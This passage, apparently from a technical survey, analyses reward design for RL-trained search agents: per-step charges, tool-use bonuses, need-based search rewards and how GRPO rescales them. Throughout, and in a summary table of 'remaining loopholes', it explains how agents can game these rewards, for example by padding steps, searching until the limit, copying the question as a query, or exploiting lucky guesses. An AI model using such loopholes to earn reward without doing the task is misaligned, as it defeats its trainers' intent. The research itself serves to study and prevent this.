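When each step earns a positive reward, an agent that finishes early gives up the rewards for the remaining steps. Suppose the agent in the corridor earns $b$ for each step and the training software stops the episode after 20 steps. Taking the good exit on the fifth step earns $1 + 5b$, while wandering until the limit earns $20b$. Wandering earns more if $b$ exceeds 1/15, or about 0.067.

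A longer limit makes this worse. With no limit and $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of just over 0.01 per step is enough to keep the agent in the corridor forever, even though leaving would immediately earn about a hundred times the bonus for one step.

Giving the bonus only to agents that eventually finish helps less than it seems to, because an agent can still wander for 19 steps and leave on the last one if an exit is within reach. A search agent can always do this, since it can write an answer at any time.

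### How GRPO magnifies a small charge

In basic GRPO, as the first section noted, even a small reward or penalty can become the entire training signal when every rollout gets the same task reward. Small penalties therefore aren't necessarily safe, although these calculations suggest they are.

Suppose three rollouts for the same question are all correct and score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 after small charges for steps. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.008. Dividing by it gives advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives +1, 0 and −1.) If the outcome reward $R$ is the same for every rollout and rollout $i$ takes $n_i$ steps, the charge drops out:

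$$A_i = \frac{(R - c\,n_i) - (R - c\,\bar{n})}{c\,\sigma_n} = -\frac{n_i - \bar{n}}{\sigma_n}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ and $\sigma_n$ are the average and standard deviation of the number of steps. Making the per-step penalty 100 times smaller changes nothing, unless the penalty becomes comparable to the tiny constant that software often adds to avoid dividing by zero.

The outcome reward $R$ also cancels, so the same thing happens when all three rollouts fail. Scores of 0, −0.01 and −0.02 give the same advantages, and the rollout that fails quickest gets the largest one.

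When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the penalty per search has little effect on the advantages. If one rollout is correct after one search, another is correct after three, and a third is wrong after one, a penalty of 0.01 per search gives advantages of about +0.73, +0.69 and −1.41, respectively.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measures how strongly a group's rewards move the model. When rewards are only 0 or 1, GRPO pushes the model from its wrong answers towards its right ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight rollouts, this is 0.5 when four are right, about 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. If all eight are right but four of them searched once, and each search lowers the reward by 0.01, the rewards again split four and four. The push away from searching then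 has a strength of 0.5 despite the small difference in reward, which is as strong as any push towards a correct answer.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards leaves only the sign of their difference.

**Evidence from other tasks.** Experiments on the division mostly come from tasks without search charges, but they fit this pattern. The division does little when rewards are simply right or wrong, and more when they differ by small amounts:

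- *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a system that recommends items and earns a reward according to how many people named them. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the division stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. With fractional rewards, it can give one vote out of 40 the same weight as all 40. One model's training went badly wrong under this reward, but another model trained normally once the researchers had added a control on length.
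- *AlphaBet* (2026) compares training with and without the division for a model that forecasts events and earns more for better probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme, although it picked the right outcome about as often.
- In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when another model supplied a noisy, finely graded reward. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.
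- On school mathematics problems, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found only small differences. Four versions of the training formula, some without the division, ended within 4 percentage points of each other.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends dropping the division, the repair mentioned earlier. A penalty of 0.01 then produces advantages of about 0.01, and the designer can again control the penalty's effect by changing its size.

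DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead discards questions that every rollout answers correctly or every rollout gets wrong, as Lin and colleagues explain. This removes the groups in which a charge would be the only signal. It also removes the easiest cases for teaching an agent to search less, since an agent that always answers correctly after five needless searches learns nothing from those questions.

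### A charge and a bonus on the same agent

*ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained several copies of one agent on the same data with different rewards for using tools. The agent answers questions about images, such as what a landmark is called, and can search by text or by image. It started from a 7-billion-parameter model and was trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question.

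Three of the rewards bear on fixed charges and bonuses. The table gives their values for correctly formatted rollouts.

| Rollout | Charge for using tools | Neither | Bonus for using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tool | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with a tool | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, no tool | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with a tool | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The penalty multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.9 if the agent called any tool. Yan and colleagues took this rule from an earlier system, MMSearch-R1. The penalty applies once, so a second call doesn't reduce the reward further. The bonus adds 1 for any tool call, with a weight of 0.2 in the total reward.

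The next table shows the results on five test sets. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of questions on which the agent called a tool at least once.

| Test set | Charge | Neither | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 56.9 / 83.4 | 61.6 / 99.9 | 58.8 / 99.8 |
| InfoSeek | 49.7 / 83.2 | 52.1 / 100 | 50.3 / 100 |
| SimpleVQA | 54.7 / 63.4 | 58.5 / 99.0 | 56.7 / 98.0 |
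| LiveVQA | 29.1 / 88.4 | 32.3 / 100 | 31.2 / 100 |
| MMSearch | 48.2 / 91.2 | 58.5 / 100 | 46.8 / 100 |

Yan and colleagues call the agent trained with the fixed penalty "tool-shy". It searched less than the agent trained with neither the penalty nor the bonus, and was less accurate on every test set. But it still used tools on most questions, and on LiveVQA and MMSearch it used them more often than the untrained model, which used them on 71.4% and 86.2% of questions, respectively.

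The accuracy lost by searching less has to be weighed against the money and time saved. On SimpleVQA, the search penalty prevented searches on about 36 of every 100 questions and lost about 4 correct answers, or one for every nine searches avoided. Yan and colleagues put the price of a thousand live searches at $0.50. At one search per question, each lost answer saved about half a cent and some waiting time, which suggests that the penalty was too high. On MMSearch, the number of correct answers lost was greater than the number of searches avoided, but the test set has only 171 questions, so the difference in accuracy is about 18 answers.

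The penalty shouldn't have had this effect on a perfect optimiser. Searching still earns more reward whenever 0.9 times the accuracy with a search exceeds the accuracy without one. For example, if a search gives a 50% chance of a correct answer, the agent should search unless it is at least 45% likely to be right from memory.

GRPO may explain part of the gap. When all eight rollouts are correct and only some used a tool, the only difference in reward is between 0.91 and 1, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. When all eight fail, the penalty has no effect because it only scales the reward for success. The strongest training signal about tool use therefore comes from easy questions, and the agent may carry the habit of avoiding tools over to harder ones. The untrained model could answer about a third of the training questions without tools at least once in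 eight attempts.

The agent with the bonus used tools on nearly every question, which Yan and colleagues describe as a classic case of reward hacking. But the agent with neither a penalty nor a bonus did the same. An agent that isn't penalized for searching and sometimes gains from it will tend to search every time, so the call rates alone don't show that the bonus changed anything.

Accuracy was about 4 points lower on average with the bonus. Once all eight rollouts use a tool, they all get the bonus and GRPO subtracts it, so any harm probably came earlier in training. At that stage, if every answer in a group was wrong, the bonus favoured the rollouts that had called a tool, however carelessly. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, especially on MMSearch.

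Yan and colleagues' preferred reward depends on whether each question needed a search, which the next section takes up.

### Agents that stop answering

An agent can also avoid a bad result by not finishing. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Search-R1 and compared its exact-match reward with the F1 score, which gives partial credit.

Training with F1 was unstable, even though partial credit should make learning easier. The average score would suddenly drop because the agent gave an answer in fewer rollouts. Among the rollouts that did contain an answer, accuracy stayed about the same.

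Xu and colleagues explain this by noting that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, so the agent can skip the effort of answering without losing anything. That can't be the full explanation, because a guess sometimes earns a positive reward and a missing answer never does, so answering is still better on average. The exact-match reward also gives zero in both cases, yet training with it was stable. The reward also didn't penalize effort, so an agent gained nothing by saving it.

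The equal rewards better explain why an agent doesn't start answering again than why it stopped. Once it has stopped, most of its rollouts earn zero, and a wrong answer earns no more than no answer, so training gives it little incentive to resume. Something else must start the decline, and GRPO's division can't be the cause because these runs used PPO.

The repair subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers:

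$$R = \text{F1} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

These are penalties for failing to act, the reverse of a penalty per step. Even a wrong answer now gets a higher reward than no answer. Training became stable, and accuracy rose above the level reached with the exact-match reward. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers over seven benchmarks.

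| Reward | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| F1 with both penalties | 42.9 | 32.1 |

The penalty for silence addresses the observed problem directly, while the penalty for not searching encourages the agent to search even when it already knows the answer, as the search reward in *SIGHT* does. Xu and colleagues tested the two penalties together, so their results don't show whether the penalty for not searching was needed.

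A penalty per step would have the opposite effect. If answering took a penalised step, giving no answer would earn slightly more than giving a wrong one, and an agent with almost no chance of being right would do best by not answering. A designer who penalises steps should therefore also penalise a missing answer by more than the step penalty it avoids.

### Charging for length

Language models use computation for every word they write, so designers may also penalise length. In basic GRPO, a length penalty has the most effect when every rollout for a question gets the same result. If all are correct, it favours the shortest, as the designer intends. Once answers become so short that some are wrong, the difference between right and wrong dominates again, which limits the loss of accuracy.

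If every answer in a group is wrong, the length penalty favours giving up sooner. On the earlier question that one rollout in 32 gets right, most groups of eight contain no success, so in those groups the length penalty alone determines what the model learns. This can teach the model to write less on the questions where longer work might have helped. Multiplying the reward for success by a factor that falls with length avoids this, because wrong answers earn zero at any length.

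GRPO also has an unintended effect on length. In its standard form, it averages each rollout's training signal over the rollout's tokens, so each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer is discouraged a quarter as much as each token in a 500-token one. *What Broke & Why* warns that this favours long wrong answers.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with this formula did write longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. Harder questions could also explain this, since they lead to longer answers and more mistakes. Still, a designer who sees answers getting longer but not more accurate should check the formula before adding a penalty. DAPO, for example, uses a different formula that averages over all the tokens in a group.

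Xu and colleagues saw an agent reason more even though the reward included no bonus for reasoning. In their original prompt, they told the agent to reason in a marked block each time it received new information. Late in training, the number of these blocks surged and performance collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, rollouts with more blocks tended to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.43), while in a stable run there was almost no relationship. The agent may have learned to add blocks because they happened to accompany success.

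Changing the prompt prevented the collapse without a length penalty. The new prompt let the agent search or answer directly, and average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2% with the 7B model and from 28.9% to 29.7% with the 3B model.

The choice of training method can also reduce searching without a charge. Xu and colleagues trained the 7B model in three ways with the same exact-match reward:

| Training method | Average searches | Average accuracy |
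|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.97 | 42.2% |
| GRPO | 1.44 | 43.3% |
| REINFORCE | 1.35 | 43.7% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler method that uses neither PPO's second network nor GRPO's group average. On questions that need a single fact, the REINFORCE agent averaged 1.02 searches and the PPO agent 1.96, and both answered 52.0% of the questions correctly. A per-search penalty of the right size might have taught the PPO agent to search as little, but the REINFORCE agent learned to do so without a penalty, and so without the risk of setting one too high.

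### Paying for another search

Some designers worry more about agents that give up after one bad search. *ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) gave an agent a bonus for every search after the first. To stop the agent from searching forever, Dao and Le gave the bonus only if the rollout ended with an answer in the required format, whether or not the answer was correct.

This condition stops an agent from earning the bonus without finishing, but the agent can still search until the last moment and then submit any answer. With a hypothetical bonus of 0.1 for each search after the first and a limit of ten searches, a wrong answer after ten searches would earn 0.9 in bonuses, almost as much as a correct answer after one search.

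Dao and Le trained a 3B model on questions about the Apollo 3 mission, with and without the bonus. They tested it on 32 held-out passages.

| | With retry bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 46.88%, at step 250 | 25.00%, at step 350 |
| Accuracy had fallen to zero by | step 450 | step 700 |

The highest scores correspond to 15 and 8 correct answers, a difference of seven questions on one narrow topic. Comparing runs by their highest scores also favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

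The collapse matters at least as much as the peak. The run without the bonus collapsed too, so the bonus can't be the only cause, but the run with it collapsed sooner. Dao and Le suggest overfitting, unstable training or a poor balance between the rewards as possible causes. They leave an analysis of the agent's queries to later work, so it's unclear whether endless retrying caused the collapse.

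**GRPO cancels a search bonus.** *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful rule. Its agent answers questions using the live web and makes 14 attempts at each training question. If all the successful attempts used search, each of them earns an extra 1.0.

The rule gives no reward for a failed search, and none on a question that the agent answered from memory at least once. An agent can't increase its reward by adding searches to a wrong answer.

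The rule may also have almost no effect. Whenever it applies, every correct attempt used a search, so they all get the bonus. The accuracy rewards in the group change from 0 and 1 to 0 and 2, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which also magnifies tiny penalties, removes the difference. If three of the 14 attempts are correct, their advantage is about +1.91 and the others' is about −0.52, with or without the bonus. The bonus only makes formatting count for less relative to accuracy.

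The agent did improve, and it searched more. On WebPuzzle, a set of difficult web questions that Shi and colleagues built, reinforcement learning had these effects:

| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Search rounds before | Search rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9% | 37.6% | 1.85 | 2.51 |
| Pangu-7B | 30.3% | 38.1% | 1.84 | 2.89 |

The extra reward probably contributed little to the gain in accuracy, most of which came after a change in the task reward. With the Qwen model, accuracy was only 29.1% after 80 training steps. Shi and colleagues then switched to a stricter answer grader, and accuracy reached 37.6% over the next 40 steps. When they continued with the lenient grader instead, accuracy barely improved.

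More searching also helped more on some question sets than others. On English versions of the WebPuzzle questions, Shi and colleagues' agent scored 26.1% with an average of 14.7 queries, while an earlier agent, R1-Searcher, scored 13.7% with 1.9. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, the scores were almost the same, 58.4% and 57.9%, but Shi and colleagues' agent used 10.4 queries and R1-Searcher used 2.3. The agents differ in training data and language as well as rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their agent over-searches on simple questions.

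## Can the cost of searching depend on whether the search was needed?

A search can be useless on one question and decide the answer to the next, but a uniform penalty lowers the reward equally for both.

Several designers therefore estimate during training whether each search was needed, and set the reward accordingly. The designs differ mainly in how they estimate need, and an agent can exploit the errors each method makes.

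### How many searches could an agent skip?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured over-search and under-search in two trained 7B agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. The test questions came from four benchmarks that require several facts per answer. They tested each search like this:

1. A separate language model, QwQ-32B, splits the rollout into steps.
2. Software takes everything the agent wrote before the search and adds a sentence committing it to answer the query from its own knowledge.
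3. The agent answers the query without searching.
4. QwQ-32B compares this answer with the one the agent reached after searching. If they are equivalent, the search counts as over-search.

By this test, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its searches and R1-Searcher 20.2%.

The test checks only whether the two answers agree, so a search that leaves a wrong answer in place also counts as unnecessary. It also relies on hindsight, because a search that confirms a likely answer counts as unnecessary even if it was worth making. The share of searches that the agents should have skipped, given what they knew, may be well below 27.7%.

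To measure under-search, Wu and colleagues took the steps where the agent didn't search and compared its answer with a stronger model's. Search-R1 was wrong in 34% of these steps and R1-Searcher in 63%. Some of those errors may come from faulty reasoning that no search would have fixed.

They also compared the number of searches with the number of facts that each question was built from. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts, Search-R1 made more searches than there were facts on 51.2% of questions. It answered about 17% of these correctly, compared with 31% of the questions where the numbers matched. Many of the extra searches were probably retries on questions that were going badly, rather than searches for something the agent already knew.

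### Confidence in the search query

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence in its search queries as a sign of whether it could identify what it needed. They measured confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in a rollout's queries. Among five attempts at the same question, those with a higher minimum were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six.

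Their method, β-GRPO, rewards a correct answer only if this minimum is above a threshold $\beta$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } \min_k p_k > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token in the queries. A rollout with no searches only has to be correct.

Two training runs started from the same 3B Search-R1 agent and differed only in the reward. Average exact-match accuracy was 34.4% with the shaped reward at $\beta = 0.4$, compared with 30.9% with the plain outcome reward. Over-search barely changed, from 21.1% to 19.9%, while under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Varying the threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 made little difference. A model trained from scratch with the shaped reward didn't learn to search effectively.

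The probability a model assigns to the wording of a query doesn't measure whether it needs to search. The easiest way to write a high-probability query is to copy the question, and the trained agent did this in the one example that Wu and colleagues print. When asked which country a football club is in, it searched for the question almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99.

The rule also works against long or repeated searches, because every extra token is another chance to fall below the threshold, while a correct guess without a search always passes. If each token independently passes 95% of the time, one ten-token query passes about 60% of the time, but three such queries all pass only about 21% of the time.

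### Checking each step against memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HiPRAG*, moved the test of each step into training itself. The software splits each rollout into steps and checks whether each search was necessary and whether each step without one was safe. In outline, the reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{answer and format}} + \lambda_p \cdot \frac{\text{number of good steps}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

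A good step is either a search for something the model didn't know or a step without a search that didn't need one.

*HiPRAG* (2025), a preprint, reports that its 7B agent reached 67.2% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. The next best system scored 62.1%. The agent's over-search rate was 2.3%, compared with more than 27% for agents from earlier work. The preprint also compares three methods using the same 3B model and training algorithm. Search-R1 averaged 2.45 searches per question, β-GRPO 2.15 and HiPRAG 1.75.

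The preprint also shows what happens when the bonus targets only one kind of mistake. All three rows use the same 3B model.

| Mistakes the bonus targets | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |

Targeting only over-search lowered accuracy by more than five points and didn't reduce over-search any further. The agent more often answered from memory when it should have searched.

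An agent can increase its share of good steps by adding easy ones. If it takes two steps and one is a pointless search, it scores 50%. Adding eight steps that state obvious facts would raise the score to 90% without removing the pointless search.

*SAAS*, a later paper by a different team, reports much less favourable results for HiPRAG. HiPRAG made more searches than Search-R1, 1.89 against 1.47 with the 3B model and 2.19 against 1.25 with the 7B model. The 7B HiPRAG agent searched on every question it could have answered from memory. HiPRAG's own check judges individual steps, while this one judges whole questions. That difference might explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain why the order of the search counts reversed. The teams may have trained or prompted the agents differently, so the 2.3% figure needs an independent check.

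### The fewest searches that have worked

A designer can also judge from results whether searches were needed. If the agent has answered a question correctly after one search, a rollout with four searches on the same question probably included some unnecessary ones.

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, record the smallest number of searches $n$ that has led to a correct answer on each question at any point in training. A later rollout with $m$ searches earns:

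$$R = 0.5\,\text{F1} + 0.5\,T, \qquad T = \begin{cases} e^{-0.75\max(0,\,m-n)} & \text{if F1} \geq 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Badly formatted output gets a reward of −1. If the record is one search, a perfect answer gets 1 after one search, about 0.74 after two and 0.61 after three.

The training prompt also includes one example of a successful rollout and written advice, which a language model produces by comparing good and bad rollouts. Lan and colleagues tested these parts separately on HotpotQA with a 7B model.

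| Training set-up | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| With the search reward | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| With advice and an example | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| With all three | 54.1 | 1.62 |

Used alone, the search reward halved the number of searches and lowered F1 by two points. That makes sense if avoiding a search is worth more than about 0.018 of a correct answer. But when a language model graded the answers, the loss was five points, which raises the threshold to about 0.044. When the prompt also included the advice and the example, the same reward barely reduced accuracy but saved fewer searches.

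Across four benchmarks, the full system made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an agent trained on outcomes. On MuSiQue, where every question needs at least two facts, it averaged only about 1.3 searches and was slightly less accurate than ReSearch. It also searched slightly less on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. It seems to have searched too little on the hardest questions.

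The record can only go down, so one lucky guess without a search sets it to zero permanently. The agent made 12 attempts at each question in each of ten passes through the training data, 120 in all. If 30 of those attempts are guesses and each has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. Once one does, an honest answer based on one search earns 0.74 instead of 1.

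A perfect optimiser would still search, since a 5% chance of a reward of 1 is worth much less than a good chance of 0.74. But GRPO can reinforce a lucky guess more strongly than a correct answer found by searching. Suppose that out of 12 attempts, one is a lucky guess, six are correct after one search and five are wrong. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +1.41, almost twice the roughly +0.73 that each correct searched answer gets.

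*SAAS* takes its minimum from the current attempts only, so old luck doesn't accumulate. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts without search and another with it. If at least two attempts without search succeed, the question needs no search. If none succeeds but some attempt with search does, the question needs one. Any other result leaves the question undetermined. The total reward is F1 plus a search term, which applies only when F1 is exactly 1:

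$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -\alpha N & \text{no search needed} \\ -\alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{search needed} \\ 0 & \text{undetermined} \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the number of searches in the rollout, and $N_{\min}$ is the fewest in any correct rollout from the group with search.

Requiring two successes gives some protection against lucky guesses. An agent with a 20% chance of guessing an answer gets at least two right in five attempts without search 26% of the time. With a threshold of one success, the figure would be 67%, and accuracy was indeed lower at that setting, at 43.1% compared with 45.8%. Yes-or-no questions remain a problem because an agent guessing at random would get at least two of five right 81% of the time.

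With the 3B model, the agent scored 45.8% with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. With the 7B model, it scored 48.7% with 0.97 searches, compared with 42.9% and 1.25. It still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 83% for Search-R1.

### When the estimate of need cancels out

The estimates in SAAS and LightSearcher affect training less often than their formulas suggest. Suppose every attempt in the SAAS group with search is correct. If the question needed a search, rollout $i$ earns:

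$$1 - \alpha(N_i - N_{\min}) = (1 + \alpha N_{\min}) - \alpha N_i$$

The part in brackets is the same for every rollout, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. The agent gets the same update as it would on a question that needed no search. In LightSearcher, the recorded minimum multiplies the search term by a constant when every attempt is perfectly correct, and GRPO removes that constant when it divides by the standard deviation.

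The estimate matters more when some attempts fail. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and the only correct attempt made four searches, a flat penalty of $\alpha$ per search would cut its reward from 1 to 0.6. SAAS leaves the reward at 1 because no correct attempt made fewer searches.

The timing of the penalty may therefore matter as much as the estimate. SAAS trains on accuracy alone until performance stops improving, then adds the search penalty. In the 3B run, searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0 after the switch, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. Applying the search penalty from the start reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. A fixed penalty on search calls did worse than no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

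### Whether the answer depends on the documents

LightSearcher and SAAS always count a lucky guess made without searching as efficient. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) can reward a searched answer more than a guess, because it estimates both whether the agent could have answered from memory and whether the answer relied on the search results.

They train two small classifiers on the model's internal activations. One reads the activations at the end of the question and estimates $b$, the probability that the model can answer without documents. The other reads them at the answer and estimates $d$, the probability that the answer would change if software deleted the retrieved documents. The labels come from running both tests on a separate set of 300 questions. For a rollout with $N$ searches, the reward is:

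$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{badly formatted} \\ 0.05 & \text{wrong} \\ 1 + 0.5\,b & \text{correct, no search} \\ 1 + 0.6\,d\,(1-b) - 0.02 \cdot \mathbb{1}[N > 1] & \text{correct, with a search} \end{cases}$$

| Correct rollout | Model probably doesn't know ($b = 0.1$) | Model probably knows ($b = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| One search, answer relies on it ($d = 0.9$) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
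| Two or more searches, answer relies on them ($d = 0.9$) | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| One search, answer doesn't rely on it ($d = 0.1$) | 1.05 | 1.01 |

A lucky guess on a question the model probably can't answer gets a reward of 1.05, compared with 1.49 for finding the answer. But Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate of need, $b$, cancels out when every attempt at a question uses search, is correct and incurs the same search penalty. In that case, $b$ has no effect on which attempts training favours.

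On NQ, a benchmark of mostly single-fact questions, Search-G1's 3B agent scored 45.3% with 2.09 searches per question, compared with 35.2% and 3.28 for Search-R1. This version of Search-R1 received a fixed bonus of 0.5 for correct answers without a search, so its reward wasn't based on the outcome alone. At 7B, Search-G1 scored 51.2% with 1.86 searches, and Search-R1 scored 41.7% with 3.09. For each 3B agent, human annotators also checked 180 correct answers that it gave after searching. The retrieved evidence fully supported 73% of Search-G1's answers and 47% of Search-R1's.

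The second search incurs a penalty of 0.02, and later searches incur none. The agent could make at most four rounds of searches, which limits unnecessary searching, but if the limit were 100, nothing in the reward would discourage the last 98.

On 2Wiki, the 3B agent made 3.58 searches per question with no search penalty, 2.81 with a penalty of 0.02, and 3.57 with a penalty of 0.05. A larger penalty shouldn't encourage searching, so some of these differences may reflect unstable training, although each figure is an average over four runs.

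An agent can also raise $d$ by accepting whatever the documents say. Its answers then depend more on the documents, which is fine only if the documents are right. The reward for reliance also encourages searching in general. Without that reward, the same agent averaged 1.99 searches on 2Wiki and lost only 1.4 points of accuracy.

### Estimates that go out of date

A model's knowledge changes during training. In the preliminary experiments for *SAAS*, the share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. An estimate made before training would still count many of those questions as needing a search. When *SAAS* froze the estimate at its starting value, accuracy was 42.8% instead of 45.8%.

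Classifiers can go out of date even faster, because training also changes the activations they take as input. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks a positive case above a negative one, where 50% is chance. After 150 updates without refitting, the 3B classifier for need had fallen to 48% and the one for reliance to 59%. When refitted every 25 updates, the two classifiers scored 79% and 88%.

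Skipping the refit harmed the agent's performance less than its classifiers'. The agent's accuracy on 2Wiki fell only from 36.8% to 35.7%, but it made 3.23 searches per question instead of 2.81. Keeping the estimate current therefore matters more for saving searches than for accuracy.

### Paying for effort only when the answer earns credit

In *LexiHorizon*, which rewards search effort instead of charging for it, a language model grades the answer $y$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With $N$ tool calls, the accuracy reward and the bonus for effort are:

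$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9\,y \qquad R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15) \cdot R_{\text{acc}}$$

The agent loses reward for formatting errors and repetition, and the total has upper and lower limits.

The bonus is worth at most 15% of the accuracy reward, so a worse answer can't earn more than a better one. A fully correct answer earns at least 0.9, while an answer graded 0.75 earns at most about 0.78, even after 30 calls. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so an agent can't increase it by making more.

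Before that point, the reward doesn't depend on whether a call was needed. If the agent finds the answer with its first call, 29 more calls can raise the reward by up to 0.13. These calls don't have to be searches, because the agent can also run Python code, and printing a number would count. The repetition penalty would apply to exact repeats, but it might miss slight variations.

The trained 9B agent scored 59.8% on XBench, a benchmark of difficult searches, compared with 51.1% for its starting model. It gained 3.9 points on WebWalkerQA and 2.1 on BrowseComp-ZH. No experiment trained the agent without the bonus, so the bonus's share of these gains is unknown.

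The agent, which cleared old search results from its context, averaged 54.9 tool calls, far more than the number the bonus rewards. An otherwise identical agent that kept all its old results averaged 29.5 calls with the same bonus. Clearing old results made room for the extra searching.

### Questions the agent always fails

Designs that reward or penalize searching only when the answer is correct give no guidance on questions the agent always gets wrong, which was also a limit of the earlier diversity bonus. They also do not penalize over-search on those questions, where the most searches may be wasted.

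*LexiHorizon* shows how the gap can affect training. When the agent's working memory was halved, many rollouts ran out of space before producing an answer. The effort bonus was still available in principle, but those rollouts received no reward, and tool use fell sharply instead of rising.

### Which comparisons are like for like

The β-GRPO comparison changes only the reward, as does the LightSearcher experiment with and without the search term in its reward. HiPRAG's search counts come from one model and one training algorithm. Cheng and colleagues trained all their agents on the same data with the same search engine, but they adapted several rival methods, including SAAS and β-GRPO, to fit this setup. Their 3B agent had no clear advantage in accuracy or number of searches over the best rival on each measure.

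Search counts from different papers aren't comparable. On NQ, a 3B SAAS agent averaged 0.72 searches in the paper that introduced it and 2.12 in Cheng and colleagues' adapted version.

| Design | Estimate of need | Effect on accuracy | Effect on searches per question | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-GRPO | Model's confidence in its query wording | 30.9% to 34.4%, like for like | 2.15, against 2.45 for Search-R1 | Copy the question as the query |
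| HiPRAG | Check of each step against the model's memory | 67.2%, against 62.1% for the next best system | 2.45 to 1.75 in its own test, but 1.47 to 1.89 in another team's | Add easy steps to raise the share of good ones |
| LightSearcher | Fewest searches that ever succeeded | F1 of 54.5 to 54.1, like for like | 2.06 to 1.62, like for like | A lucky guess lowers the record for good |
| SAAS | Success without search, and fewest searches in current successes | 41.2% to 45.8%, against Search-R1 | 1.47 to 1.13, against Search-R1 | Guessable questions count as known |
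| Search-G1 | Classifiers for what the model knows and whether it relied on documents | 35.2% to 45.3%, against a modified Search-R1 | 3.28 to 2.09, against the same agent | Searches after the second are free, and credulity pays |
| LexiHorizon | None, only a nonzero answer score | 51.1% to 59.8% for the whole system | Effect of the bonus unknown | Pad easy questions with up to 30 calls |

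## How can proxy behaviour be measured and reduced?

A loophole in a reward does harm only once an agent finds it. To tell whether an agent has found one, a designer needs a definition of reward hacking and a measurement that training can't influence.

### Comparing how two rewards rank policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The shaped reward and the task reward are *hackable* if there are two policies for which:

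$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) < J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) > J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

A shaped reward is hackable if an agent can earn more of it while getting worse at the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each relevant document found earns 0.1. This reward is hackable because an agent that finds one document and answers correctly 80% of the time averages 0.9, while one that finds four and answers correctly 70% of the time averages 1.1.

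Very few rewards pass this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same score. A potential that follows the rules given earlier passes, because it keeps the whole ranking. But even an evidence reward of 0.1 for the first relevant document only can fail:

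| Policy | Task reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One search | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Two searches | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two searches 55% of the time, otherwise memory | 0.62 | 0.675 |

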